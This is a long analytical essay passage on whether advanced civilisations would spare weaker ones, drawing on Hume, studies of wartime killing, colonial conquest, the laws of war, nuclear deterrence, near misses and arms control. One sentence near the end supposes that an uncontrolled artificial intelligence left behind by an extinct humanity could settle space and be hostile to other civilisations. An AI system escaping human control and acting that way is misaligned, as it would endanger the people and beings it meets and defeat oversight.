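Trade and the fear of retaliation give a country reasons not to attack others, but neither protects people who have nothing it needs and no way of hurting it. This matters for predictions about advanced civilisations because they would usually be stronger than anyone they met.

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the philosopher David Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak to resist us or make us feel their anger. He concluded that we ought to treat them gently but would owe them no justice, and that they would keep their possessions only as long as we let them. For Hume, justice is a set of rules that people keep because doing so is useful, and the strong gain nothing by keeping them with the helpless. He thought Europeans had imagined they had this much power over the peoples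 they called Indians, and had thrown off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity".

Game theory leads to the same conclusion. If one of the two towns in the prisoner's dilemma can never fight back, the other does better by raiding it every year, no matter how likely they are to meet again.

Peace may leave the weaker side little better off than war would. Suppose A and B dispute land worth 100, A has a 98% chance of winning a war, and the war would cost A only 1. Fighting is then worth 97 to A, so A will reject any settlement that leaves B with more than 3. B may well give up the land without a fight, and because nobody dies, the theft doesn't appear in the conflict death rate.

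Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, argues that compassion offers too little protection. In Hume's account, people can feel for anyone, but they mostly help those close to them, and nobody counts as wicked for failing to help a stranger.

### Whom do societies kill in war?

If cooperation within groups extended to outsiders, larger and better-organised societies should be more careful about whom they kill in war. *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies* (Basava, 2025) tested this on 73 societies, using anthropologists' reports for 54, historians' work for 13 and archaeology for six.

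Each society has a score from 1 to 8 for how many kinds of enemy it tended to kill. The eight kinds are males and females in each of four age groups, from infants to older adults. The Aleut of Alaska score 6 to 8, because they often killed whole villages but sometimes took wives and slaves.

Basava combined population, political centralisation and the number of levels of government into one index of complexity, then fitted the equation

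expected score = *a* + *b*<sub>1</sub> × complexity + *b*<sub>2</sub> × expansion + *b*<sub>3</sub> × formal military

where expansion means violent conquest of other peoples. When the evidence gave only a range, such as 6 to 8, the model treated the true score as uncertain and centred it on the middle.

| Feature of the society | Estimated change in score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| **One unit more complexity** | −0.13 | −0.83 to 0.58 |
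| **Formal military** | −0.59 | −1.73 to 0.54 |
| **Violent expansion** | +1.04 | −0.21 to 2.20 |

All three intervals include zero, and allowing for region or date made little difference. Expansion comes closest to a clear effect, and the estimate is in the direction of more killing. In 33 of the societies, warriors at least sometimes killed people of every age and both sexes.

The intervals are wide, so complexity could still have a moderate effect in either direction. Basava also included only societies with existing descriptions of how they treated enemies, and left out wars between nation-states from the First World War onwards. Earlier studies disagreed. Keith Otterbein found that centralised societies were more likely to kill women and children, while an older survey found that peoples with more advanced farming killed fewer captives.

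The score measures only killing, so a society that spared its captives to sell them would look restrained. This matters because the largest trading societies of the last five centuries often wanted weaker peoples' labour or land more than their deaths.

### The conquest of the Americas

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and 16 horses, and two years later he had destroyed the Aztec capital. Ocean-going ships got him there, and steel, guns and horses helped him win battles. But tens of thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala and other cities opposed to the Aztecs did much of the fighting, and smallpox had already killed a large part of the capital's population. Over the next century or so, disease, war and forced labour killed most of the people of the Americas.

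Long-distance trade made conquest more profitable. Andean labourers, many of them forced to work, dug the silver at Potosí that paid for Spain's wars in Europe and for silk from China.

Some Spaniards objected strongly. The friar Bartolomé de las Casas helped persuade the king to issue laws in 1542 that banned the enslavement of Indians and limited the colonists' power over them. Settlers in Peru rebelled and killed the viceroy who tried to enforce the laws, and the king withdrew one of the most important laws.

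The Mapuche of southern Chile got better terms by fighting. They learned to use horses, destroyed the Spanish towns south of the Biobío River after 1598, and in 1641 obtained a treaty that recognised the river as a frontier. Fighting broke out again at times, but they kept most of their land for two more centuries. Chile's army, equipped with modern rifles, the telegraph and railways, had conquered them by 1883.

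### The Atlantic slave trade

Between the early sixteenth century and the 1860s, slave ships carried about 12.5 million Africans from the continent, and nearly 2 million of them died on the crossing. European merchants bought most of these people from African rulers and traders. They rarely tried to conquer the suppliers, because African states could defend themselves and tropical diseases killed Europeans quickly.

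Trade between the merchants and rulers was non-zero-sum, and both sides usually gained. They developed ways to trust each other. At Old Calabar, in what is now Nigeria, British captains handed over goods on credit, and local traders left relatives with them to guarantee that the captives would be delivered. Insurers in London covered the voyages. Robert Wright credits such "trust technologies" with widening cooperation, but here they made it easier to enslave people who had no say in the deal.

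### Nutmeg and opium

In the early seventeenth century, nearly all the world's nutmeg came from the Banda Islands, in what is now Indonesia. The Dutch East India Company, one of the first companies to sell shares to the public, wanted all of it. Island leaders had signed contracts, often under pressure, to sell only to the Dutch, but they kept selling to others. In 1621 the company's governor-general, Jan Pieterszoon Coen, invaded with armed ships and about 2,000 men. Of perhaps 15,000 islanders, only about 1,000 remained afterwards. The rest had died, fled or been enslaved elsewhere. The company took over the islanders' nutmeg trees and brought in slaves to tend them.

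The same company behaved very differently in Japan. From 1641 its merchants there lived on Dejima, an artificial island in Nagasaki harbour, and could not leave without permission. Their chief had to travel regularly to bow before the shogun, Japan's military ruler. The company put up with this because the trade was valuable and it had no hope of conquering Japan. Its values had not changed in twenty years, but the Japanese, unlike the Bandanese, could fight back.

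In the 1830s Britain bought huge amounts of Chinese tea, and British merchants helped pay for it by smuggling Indian opium into China. In 1839 a Chinese official, Lin Zexu, seized and destroyed over 1,000 tonnes of the drug. Britain responded with a fleet that included the *Nemesis*, an iron steamship able to fight its way up shallow rivers. China had to give up Hong Kong, open five ports and pay compensation. After a second war, in which France joined Britain, the opium trade was legal.

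Britain fought China even though it had a lot of trade to lose. China had no way to attack Britain, and Britain could expect more trade after a short war. Members of Parliament debated the first war in 1840, and a motion condemning the government's handling of China failed by only nine votes, though many who supported it were more troubled by the government's incompetence than by opium.

These cases are notorious, so we can't use them to estimate how often strong societies attack weak ones. Less advanced societies weren't gentler either. The Aztecs lived partly on tribute, and the Māori who enslaved the Moriori had muskets but no industry. But the cases do show that a society can cooperate well at home, trade across the world and still attack people who can't resist, sometimes because of trade, as in Banda and China.

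### Rules of war for equals

The laws of war are some of the best evidence that enemies can cooperate. Hume thought these rules lasted only while they were useful to both sides, and that a "civilised" nation fighting people who followed no rules would have to abandon its own.

The International Peace Conference's *Declaration (IV,3) concerning Expanding Bullets*, agreed at The Hague in 1899, banned bullets that flatten inside the body and tear large wounds. It applied only in wars between countries that had signed it, and stopped applying if a country that hadn't signed joined the war. *Against the laws of humanity* (Chas, 2026) explains that many people thought these bullets inhumane in wars between states but indispensable in colonial ones. The British had used them on India's north-west frontier and in Sudan. One medical writer wrote that they were for stopping "Ghazis and other fanatic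 savages".

*Reciprocity and the Law of War* (2009) argues that reciprocity still limits the law in two ways. Some rules bind a state only when its enemy has accepted the same ones, and a state may sometimes suspend a rule that its enemy breaks. The political scientist James Morrow studied how well states kept the rules in wars between 1899 and 1991. He scored each side in nine areas, such as the treatment of prisoners, according to New Rambler Review's *Gaming the Laws of War*. In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), he reports that reciprocity is stronger when both sides have ratified the relevant treaty. States comply less with rules that individual soldiers can easily break, such as the ban on shooting prisoners, than with rules on matters that governments decide, such as the use of poison gas.

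Civilians can seldom retaliate, and treaties seem to protect them less well. In *Covenants Without the Sword*, Valentino, Huth and Croco (2006) studied wars between states from 1900 to 2003 and found no evidence that signatories of the Hague or Geneva Conventions deliberately killed fewer civilians. States killed more civilians in long wars, wars of attrition, campaigns against guerrillas and wars for ambitious aims such as conquest. Ethnic or religious differences between the two sides did not explain the killing.

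Fazal and Greene (2014), in *A Particular Difference*, thought it more important to look at whether a European state was fighting a non-European one, because the laws of war developed among European states. They added this factor to three earlier analyses, including that of Valentino and colleagues. In wars between European and non-European states, the two sides were significantly more likely to target civilians and to break the laws of war generally. The finding fits the idea that the rules protected only the group of states that shared them, though it can't separate the effect of prejudice from that of the weakness of many of Europe's opponents.

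The law has since become less conditional. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 require states to respect them "in all circumstances", whatever the enemy does. The Lieber Institute's *Reciprocity Without Retaliation* (2026) says that soldiers and governments still expect restraint to be mutual. Practice has also changed. *Double standards in US warfare* (2009) argues that by the end of the twentieth century the United States had abandoned its double standards about which civilians deserved protection, although its wars still killed civilians. Guided weapons probably helped, because an air force that can hit one building has less reason to bomb a whole district.

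### What ended slavery and the empires?

Technology alone did not end slavery. The cotton gin, a machine patented in 1794 that separates cotton fibre from seeds, made slavery in the American South far more profitable. The number of enslaved people in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860.

Britain's campaign against the slave trade is probably the best evidence that a strong country will sometimes pay heavily to help people who can do nothing for it. After Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807, Britain spent decades trying to stop other countries' slave ships. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that this campaign cost Britain nearly 2% of its national income a year for sixty years, which is hard to explain by self-interest. Some historians, most famously Eric Williams in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944),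 have argued that Britain gave up slavery once it was no longer profitable. Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that Britain's slave trade was still thriving when Parliament banned it.

The British campaigners relied mainly on moral argument. They organised petitions and a boycott of slave-grown sugar, and cheap printing helped them reach a large public. But enslaved people also made slavery harder to maintain by revolting. Those in the French colony of Saint-Domingue rose up in 1791, and later defeated Napoleon's army and founded Haiti. A huge revolt in Jamaica at the end of 1831 helped convince Parliament that slavery could not last, and it passed an abolition act in 1833. Under the act, the government paid £20 million in compensation to the owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved.

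Resistance was probably more important in ending the European empires. In 1898, at Omdurman in Sudan, an army under British command killed over 10,000 men and lost about 50. In 1954, Vietnamese forces with Chinese-supplied artillery surrounded a French army at Dien Bien Phu and forced it to surrender. By then, modern weapons had spread, colonised peoples had organised mass movements, and the Second World War had nearly bankrupted Britain and France. In Hume's terms, these changes allowed the colonised to make the strong feel their anger.

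Moral argument also helped to end colonial rule. Empires were hard to defend after a world war fought in the name of freedom, and non-violent campaigns like Gandhi's relied partly on British voters disliking what their government did. But independence did not always bring peace between the groups that the empires had ruled. *The civilianization of war and the changing civil–military divide* describes systematic attacks on refugees when colonial rule ended in partition, as in India and Palestine.

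About 750 million people, nearly a third of humanity, lived in colonies and other dependent territories in 1945. Fewer than 2 million do today. Strong states now treat weaker peoples far better, partly because those peoples became stronger. A civilisation whose rivals could never catch up would not face that pressure.

### The expanding circle

The philosopher Peter Singer gave a more hopeful explanation in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). He argued that evolution gave people concern for their relatives and for those who return favours, and that reasoning then extended this concern. Someone who wants to justify an action to the rest of their group needs a reason that others could accept, so "it benefits me" isn't enough. They have to treat their own interests as no more important than anyone else's in the group. Once they accept this, it is hard to explain why the group's interests should matter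 more than those of outsiders. Singer compared reasoning to an escalator because it can take people to conclusions they didn't intend to reach.

Hume also thought that people's sense of justice widens over time, from the family to the society and then to other societies. But he thought it widened because people found it useful to deal with each other. If he is right, we should expect justice to stop at people who have nothing to offer, whereas if Singer is right, we should expect a society that reasons well to protect them eventually.

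Animals are a good test, because Hume said that they are in the position of his helpless creatures. Many countries have passed laws against cruelty, and the European Union has banned the barren wire cages in which farmers once kept most laying hens. But people now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens. Refrigeration, antibiotics and automated feeding let farmers raise them cheaply in vast sheds, so the number of animals that suffer has grown much faster than concern for them.

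The circle of moral concern can also shrink. Germany gave its Jewish citizens equal rights in 1871, and in the early twentieth century it led the world in several sciences. The Nazi government began taking those rights away in 1933 and later murdered about six million European Jews. Singer could rightly reply that the Nazis reasoned badly, but then his argument predicts moral progress only in societies that reason well about morality, and a society can excel at physics without doing so.

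### Are strangers in more danger?

Turchin accepts that a person's chance of dying violently has fallen at least tenfold over a few thousand years, but he doesn't think this shows how people will treat strangers. He argues that most people are reluctant to kill other human beings, but can overcome this by persuading themselves that the enemy isn't really human. War can then become more like pest control. People find it easier to see the enemy this way when the enemy speaks, dresses and worships differently.

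His evidence comes from *Warfare and the Evolution of Social Complexity*, which looks at what happened to the people of conquered cities. Genocide was about ten times as common in wars on the edge of the Eurasian steppe, where nomads fought farmers, as in wars between culturally similar groups.

Death rates can fall even if nobody becomes kinder to strangers. Suppose 3% of wars between similar peoples and 30% of wars between strangers include a massacre, and these percentages never change. As empires absorb their neighbours, fewer wars are between strangers, so a smaller share of all wars includes a massacre.

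| | Wars between similar peoples | Wars between strangers | Expected wars with a massacre |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Earlier century** | 50 | 50 | 16.5 |
| **Later century** | 90 | 10 | 5.7 |

Massacres fall by about two thirds, but a people who meet strangers for the first time and go to war with them face the same 30% risk of massacre as before. First contact with another civilisation would be a meeting of this kind.

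Turchin adds that strangers can do great harm without killing anyone. He uses "ethnocide" to mean the replacement of one culture by another, as happened across much of the Americas. Outsiders who are confident in their own morality may even do this out of kindness. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, Canadian officials took Indigenous children from their families and put them in boarding schools, and many of those officials believed they were helping.

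But cultural distance may not be the real cause of the massacres. Nomads who wanted pasture, or wanted to terrify the next city into surrendering, had less use for living farmers than a neighbouring king who hoped to tax them. Valentino and colleagues provide support for this explanation, as they found that war aims mattered and ethnic difference did not. People can also dehumanise those very like them. Most victims of Cambodia's Khmer Rouge in the 1970s were Khmer, like their killers.

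Distantly related peoples may also have less to fight about. In *War and Relatedness*, Spolaore and Wacziarg (2013) used genetic distance to measure how long ago two populations shared ancestors. They found that a pair of countries one standard deviation further apart genetically was about 24% less likely to have had a conflict between 1816 and 2001, after allowing for geography and trade. They think closely related peoples fight more because they tend to want the same things. But this is evidence about whether wars start, and Turchin's is about what happens during them. If strangers went to war 24% less often but were ten times as likely to commit genocide when they did, they would still commit it 7.6 times as often.

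A more promising reply is that contact makes outsiders more familiar. Basava reports that the Mae Enga of Papua New Guinea spared women, children and the wounded in wars between clans that also exchanged gifts and paid compensation for deaths. *Cultural Distance Between Subnational Regions is Associated With Higher Conflict* finds that countries have a higher risk of civil conflict when their regions differ more in culture, while differences between ethnic or religious groups are mostly harmless. It suggests that conflict arises when different groups live apart and rarely deal with each other. Peter Richerson, commenting on Turchin's *Can Math Explain History?*, adds that peacemakers deserve as much attention as warriors, because they invent the institutions, including the great religions, that widen the area of peace. Faster transport and communication should help with both contact and peacemaking.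 But they can do so only after groups first meet, and about twenty years of trade with the Dutch did not protect the Bandanese from conquest.

Finally, a rich society can leave weaker people alone without hardship. The Sentinelese, who live on a small island in the Bay of Bengal, have bows and arrows and want no visitors. They killed two Indian fishermen in 2006 and an American missionary in 2018. India could easily have overwhelmed them, but it did not retaliate, and it bans people from approaching the island. Neither fear of the Sentinelese nor trade with them can explain this. Indian officials know what happened to the neighbouring Great Andamanese, whose population fell from several thousand before the British settled among them in 1858 to only a few dozen a century later.

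But the island has little that anyone wants. Brazil also has a policy of leaving isolated peoples alone. It has reserved a territory larger than Portugal for the Yanomami, some of whom avoid all contact. The land contains gold, and by 2022 thousands of illegal miners had moved in, bringing malaria, mercury and guns.

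## Would aggressive civilisations destroy themselves before becoming advanced?

Strong societies have often mistreated weak ones, but the most aggressive civilisations might not live long enough to reach anybody else's planet. The self-destruction argument has three steps:

1. As technology advances, a civilisation gains weapons powerful enough to destroy it.
2. An aggressive civilisation will sooner or later turn those weapons on itself.
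3. A civilisation that has had such weapons for a very long time is therefore probably peaceful.

In Sagan's novel *Contact* (1985), an alien says that "the aggressive civilizations destroy themselves, almost always". He and the Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovskii had earlier imagined two extremes, in a passage that appears in daviddarling.info's *hazards to extraterrestrial civilizations*. Either a civilisation destroys itself within about a century of learning to communicate between the stars, or it learns to live with itself and may then last far longer than 100 million years. Tough's *An Extraordinary Event* also presumes that nuclear weapons or something similar destroy some civilisations, while others "surely" learn to cope. None of these writers had data, and as daviddarling.info points out, we can't even predict our own species' near future.

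Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, apply similar reasoning to our descendants. They argue that people can avert many extinction risks only by coordinating, so a civilisation that survived long enough to settle space should be "quite coordinated". Their argument doesn't require war to be the main danger, because a well-coordinated civilisation would also be better at preventing other possible causes of extinction, such as the accidental release of an engineered disease.

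### How much does survival tell us?

Suppose half of all civilisations are aggressive and have a 0.1 chance of surviving the dangerous period, while the rest have a 0.5 chance. Out of 1,000 civilisations, 50 aggressive ones and 250 others survive, so one survivor in six is aggressive. In general,

odds that a survivor is aggressive = odds at the start × (chance that an aggressive civilisation survives ÷ chance that another one does)

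In the example, the odds that a civilisation is aggressive fall from 1:1 at the start to 1:5 among survivors. If 90% of civilisations had been aggressive at the start, the odds would have fallen from 9:1 to 9:5, and 64% of survivors would still be aggressive.

Nobody knows how likely an intelligent species is to start out aggressive. The physicist James Trefil and the planetary scientist Michael Summers, whom Gilster quotes on Centauri Dreams, expect most to be about as warlike as we are, because natural selection doesn't reward kindness to competitors. They note that more than 20 other hominid species have disappeared. Cooper replies that humans are a sample of one, and that a harsh planet might favour species that work together.

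Sagan suspected that people fear aliens because they feel guilty about what humans have done to "civilizations only slightly more backward than we". Hope can mislead people too. Baum and colleagues observe that many writers on alien contact assume whatever scenario suits their own hopes and fears.

The length of the dangerous period also matters. Suppose half of civilisations are aggressive and have a 1% chance of destroying themselves each year, while the others have a 0.1% chance. After 100 years, 29% of the survivors are aggressive. After 1,000 years, only about one in 8,500 is. But Shklovskii and Sagan thought that a civilisation which survived its first century or so was unlikely to destroy itself later. If they were right, the aggressive share stops falling after that period, and a civilisation a million years old is no more likely to be peaceful than one that has just survived it.

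The more reliably aggression destroys civilisations, the safer it would be to meet the survivors, but the worse our own chances of survival look. In his essay for Cato Unbound, Brin finds it ironic that SETI's optimists rely on death and failure to explain why we haven't heard from anyone.

### Survivors who conquered their rivals

So far the example has only two types of civilisation, and it assumes that every aggressive one has internal rivals to fight. But one state might have conquered all the others and ended the wars between them, as Qin did in China. Suppose instead that there are three equally common types.

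| Type of civilisation | Number at the start | Chance of surviving | Survivors | Share of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Divided and aggressive** | 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 9% |
| **Cooperative** | 1,000 | 0.5 | 500 | 45% |
| **Unified by conquest** | 1,000 | 0.5 | 500 | 45% |

The dangerous period destroys most of the divided civilisations, but the conquerors survive as often as the cooperators, so the combined share of the two aggressive types falls only from 67% of civilisations to 55%. A planet with a single ruler, one form of what Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, has no rival states left to fight a nuclear war. Its ruler took power through aggression, and surviving the dangerous period gives that ruler no reason to regret it.

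The main weakness of the self-destruction argument is that, at most, it gives us a reason to think old civilisations rarely fight among themselves. Cooper's two examples, a xenophobic civilisation at peace with its own kind and a dictatorship that keeps the peace by terror, would both avoid destroying themselves.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that the powerful members of a future civilisation will mostly benefit each other through coordination. They treat powerless beings, such as farmed animals or digital minds, separately, and think their welfare will depend largely on whether the powerful care about them.

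Brin's essay contains a possible defence of Sagan. Brin thinks that most farming societies with metal weapons fell under a small ruling class, and that these rulers hold back science and merit because both threaten their position. They might never allow spaceflight. If conquest-built civilisations had only a 10% chance of surviving and becoming advanced, they would make up 14% of advanced civilisations instead of 45%, and cooperative ones would make up 71%.

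China's rulers did end their great ocean voyages in the 1430s. But the Soviet Union, which Brin counts among these ruling-class societies, launched the first satellite and the first person into space. It was trying to beat the United States, so a world government with no rival might have been less interested in space. Brin's theory is hard to test on Earth because every ruler has had rivals.

### Did nuclear weapons keep the peace?

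Humanity is the only civilisation known to have reached the dangerous period, and it may not yet be able to destroy itself completely. The nine nuclear-armed states had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's summary of its yearbook. In 2022 the climate scientist Lili Xia and her colleagues estimated that soot from a full nuclear war between the United States and Russia could block enough sunlight to starve more than five billion people. Some people would still survive and might rebuild, and the country that suffered least might rule the rest.

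Deterrence theory is a serious alternative to the second step of the argument, that aggressive civilisations will eventually use such weapons on themselves. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1981 that nuclear weapons make states cautious. In Fearon's model, making war more destructive can fail to prevent one if uncertainty grows as well. Nuclear weapons make war far more destructive but also remove much of the uncertainty, since anyone can predict what a hydrogen bomb would do to Moscow. A group of Harvard scholars called this the crystal ball effect in 1983. Europe's leaders might have backed down in 1914 if they could have foreseen the state of Europe in 1918.

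Deterrence works best when neither side can destroy the other's weapons in a surprise attack. Otherwise, each has a reason to strike first. The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with this partly by putting missiles on submarines, which are very hard to find.

The record fits Waltz's theory fairly well. Great powers had fought each other every few decades for centuries, but no two nuclear-armed great powers have fought a full-scale war. India and Pakistan fought three wars before both had openly tested nuclear weapons. They fought again in 1999, a year after their tests, but India kept its forces on its own side of the line that divides Kashmir. In May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles. SIPRI reports that both countries then took steps to avoid escalation, though its director thinks the conflict challenges the logic of deterrence. Supporters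 and critics of Waltz's theory can both reasonably cite the conflict, because nuclear weapons didn't prevent the fighting but may have helped to end it.

The political scientist John Mueller argued in 1988 that nuclear weapons were largely irrelevant to the peace between the great powers after the Second World War. In his view, the war had already taught them how terrible another major war would be, and the winners were mostly satisfied with what they had. His claim is hard to disprove because there was no Cold War without nuclear weapons to compare with the real one.

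If Waltz is right that nuclear weapons make states careful with each other, there is a serious problem with the argument that aggressive civilisations would destroy themselves. The United States and the Soviet Union threatened each other with annihilation for forty years, and both used force against weaker countries, as in Vietnam and Afghanistan. They survived because they were careful with each other. An aggressive civilisation could likewise survive the period when it is able to destroy itself, by attacking only those who can't destroy it.

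Deterrence has to keep working, though. If it has a 1% chance of failing catastrophically each year, the chance of lasting 1,000 years is about one in 23,000. Even states that are nearly always careful would eventually suffer a catastrophe. This is the best support for the second step, but its strength depends heavily on the size of the yearly risk.

### The near misses

In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges to make a Soviet submarine surface. The Americans did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to one officer on board, the captain ordered his crew to get the torpedo ready, and Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer also aboard, helped calm him. Others who served on the Soviet submarines doubt that the captain came so close to firing it.

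In November 1979, screens at the headquarters of North American air defence showed a massive Soviet missile attack because a training scenario had got into the live warning system. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which had detected nothing.

In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he doubted that the Americans would start a war with only five. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missile launches.

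In January 1995 Russian radar operators spotted a rocket rising off Norway that resembled an American missile, and aides brought President Yeltsin the case he would use to authorise a nuclear strike. Scientists had launched the rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crews.

We can't infer the probability of war from these incidents, alarming as they are. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and Soviet ground radar would soon have shown that no missiles were coming. Suppose there have been ten such incidents. If each had a 1% chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war in all ten was about 90%. If each had a 20% chance, it was about 11%. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban crisis at between one in three and even, so a single incident may have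 accounted for most of the risk.

Two of the four were peacetime false alarms, caused by machines or careless handling of them, that could have started a war nobody wanted. But a satellite error was dangerous only because two rival states kept missiles ready to fire at each other. Such accidents therefore threaten a divided civilisation more than one united by treaty or conquest.

### Eighty years without a nuclear war

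Our survival so far may be poor evidence of how likely civilisations are to destroy themselves, because any civilisation that can look back on its history has survived, whether the risk was high or low.

If the first 80 years with nuclear weapons are very dangerous, perhaps only 100 of 1,000 civilisations survive them, whereas if those years are fairly safe, perhaps 900 do. In both cases, historians in every surviving civilisation will find that theirs has never destroyed itself, so they can't use that fact alone to work out how dangerous those years were.

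Not everyone accepts this reasoning. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces fifty expert marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he should still suspect the marksmen missed on purpose. By the same logic, we should suspect that humanity's chances of surviving were good.

Even if Leslie is right, our survival is only modest evidence that the risk of self-destruction is low. As with the long peace since 1945, 80 years is too short to support a strong conclusion. We would be only a little more than twice as likely to survive that long with no risk as with a 1% yearly risk.

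The absence of smaller nuclear wars is more useful evidence, because most of them would leave survivors to record them. Nobody has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, and we would know if somebody had. Near misses are useful for the same reason. If the danger had been very high, survivors should expect to find many near misses in the archives, and historians have found quite a few.

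### Where arms control stands

Sagan thought surviving civilisations would limit how they used their new powers. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, placed such limits on their nuclear weapons for much of the last half-century. Treaties and unilateral cuts helped reduce the world's stock of warheads from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s. The two countries cooperated on this while remaining rivals, so a civilisation may not need to eliminate its aggression to make its weapons less dangerous.

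That cooperation has since broken down. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026 (CFR, *Nukes Without Limits*). It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, Russia had offered to respect the limits for another year, but the United States did not take up the offer. In May the 191 members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended their review conference without a final declaration for the third time in a row (UN News, 2026).

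The presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks. They repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". But the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that they set out no steps towards limiting their arsenals. The next day, Russia's deputy foreign minister said he saw no grounds for speaking of renewed dialogue on arms control, according to Lenta.ru's *Рябков оценил возможность продолжения переговоров по ядерному разоружению* (2026).

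The growth of China's nuclear arsenal is one of the main obstacles. SIPRI estimates that China has about 620 warheads and is adding to them faster than any other country, but even 1,000 would be only about a quarter of the American or Russian stockpile. If all three countries froze their arsenals today, China would remain far behind, while an equal cap would probably require the other two to make deep cuts. President Trump said before the summit that China had asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons, and that this was "a hard thing to do". It was a hopeful sign that, before the meeting, President Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the other two must cut deeply before it will negotiate.

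Daryl Kimball, the head of the Arms Control Association, thinks the five oldest nuclear powers should freeze the size of their forces while they negotiate. In the association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), he points out that their formal dialogue on nuclear matters has produced no tangible result on disarmament since it began in 2010. The world's total number of warheads has fallen almost every year since the Cold War, but it will probably start to rise.

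### How an aggressor could survive

Better technology may eventually protect aggressive civilisations from the consequences of their wars. Suppose A attacks first and B has 400 warheads left to fire back. A defence that stops 90% of them lets through 40, enough to ruin A, but one that stops 99.9% lets through fewer than one on average, so A has little to fear. Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, will cost an estimated $1.2 trillion according to SIPRI, and nobody has shown that such a shield could stop a large attack. B could also respond by building more missiles. But if defences someday raised an aggressive civilisation's chance of survival from 0.1 to 0.4, aggressive civilisations would make up 44% of survivors in the first example instead of one in six.

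Spreading out in space could have the same effect. If a war had an even chance of destroying each of ten settlements, and their fates were independent, the chance of losing all ten would be about one in a thousand. This helps only if the settlements can live without supplies from home, distant enemies can't easily reach them, and they are founded before a war destroys the home world. Humans built nuclear weapons twelve years before they launched a satellite, and still have no settlement that could survive the loss of Earth. A species that developed rockets long before nuclear weapons might already have spread to several worlds when its dangerous period began.

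A civilisation that destroys itself may still leave behind a danger to others. Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider the possibility that humanity goes extinct and an uncontrolled artificial intelligence it created settles space instead. That AI might be much less friendly to other civilisations than humanity would have been.

Finally, one side may become so strong that it can attack without risking its own destruction. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested using the threat of war to make the Soviet Union accept international control of nuclear weapons. The American government did not try this, and it had little more than a dozen bombs in 1947. A state with thousands of bombs and a forty-year lead could have conquered the world, and its descendants might now wrongly believe that advanced civilisations are always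 peaceful.

The same imbalance would probably exist between civilisations. In *Too Damned Quiet?* (2011), the physicist Adrian Kent doubts that advanced aliens would have lost the urge to compete, since everything alive has presumably evolved to compete for resources, though he accepts that cooperation may be the better way to survive. He also notes that great empires have often taken small and unpromising territories because their technology made conquest easy. Kent imagines three bored alien students who take over the Earth as a holiday project, using borrowed laboratory equipment. The governments on their home planet might have learned to treat each other carefully, but such a war would not put that planet in danger.

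## Would civilisations in space have reason to fight?

Kent's three students could take over the Earth with little effort only if they lived fairly close by. Light takes eight minutes to reach us from the Sun and more than four years from the next nearest star, and any aliens are probably much further away. Such distances change most of the things that lead states on Earth to trade, fight or leave each other alone.

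### What changes between the stars

Messages between civilisations in space would be extremely slow. In *MAD with aliens?*, Korhonen (2013) applies the lessons of the Cold War to aliens. He calculates that even with a million civilisations in our galaxy, neighbours would be about 200 light years apart on average, so a question and its answer would take 400 years. They could hardly build trust through repeated dealings or calm each other down in a crisis. But Baum and colleagues point out that the delay would also make a war very hard to coordinate. Slow messages would therefore mostly leave civilisations indifferent to each other, although any fear that did arise would be hard to remove.

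Moving goods between stars would be very expensive. By Korhonen's figures, a tonne of cargo travelling at a tenth of the speed of light carries as much energy as 107 million tonnes of TNT. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, that energy would cost over $12 billion, or $12 million a kilogram, not counting the cost of slowing the cargo down. That is far more than gold is worth. Such costs rule out most trade. They also rule out plunder, because stolen goods cost as much to carry as bought ones, so a conqueror would have to settle in the place it conquered.

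Sending information takes relatively little energy. *Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (Borisenko, 2026) describes a laser link that uses 20-metre telescopes and 32 kilowatts of laser light. It could send 2.56 million bits a second over ten light years, or 25,600 over a hundred. Civilisations could therefore trade scientific results, designs and music. But the economist Robin Hanson, writing in Cato Unbound, thinks such trade would be worth little over long distances, because by the time a reply arrived we would have worked out most of its contents ourselves or gone extinct.

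Attacks may be very hard to see coming, which favours war. Korhonen estimates that a telescope like Hubble might detect a simple uncrewed starship 12 to 24 hours before it hit the Earth at 12% of the speed of light. The impact would release over 20 times the energy of all the world's nuclear weapons. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) considers ships so fast that a year outside passes in less than an hour on board. Light from such a ship would arrive only 0.15 seconds before the ship.

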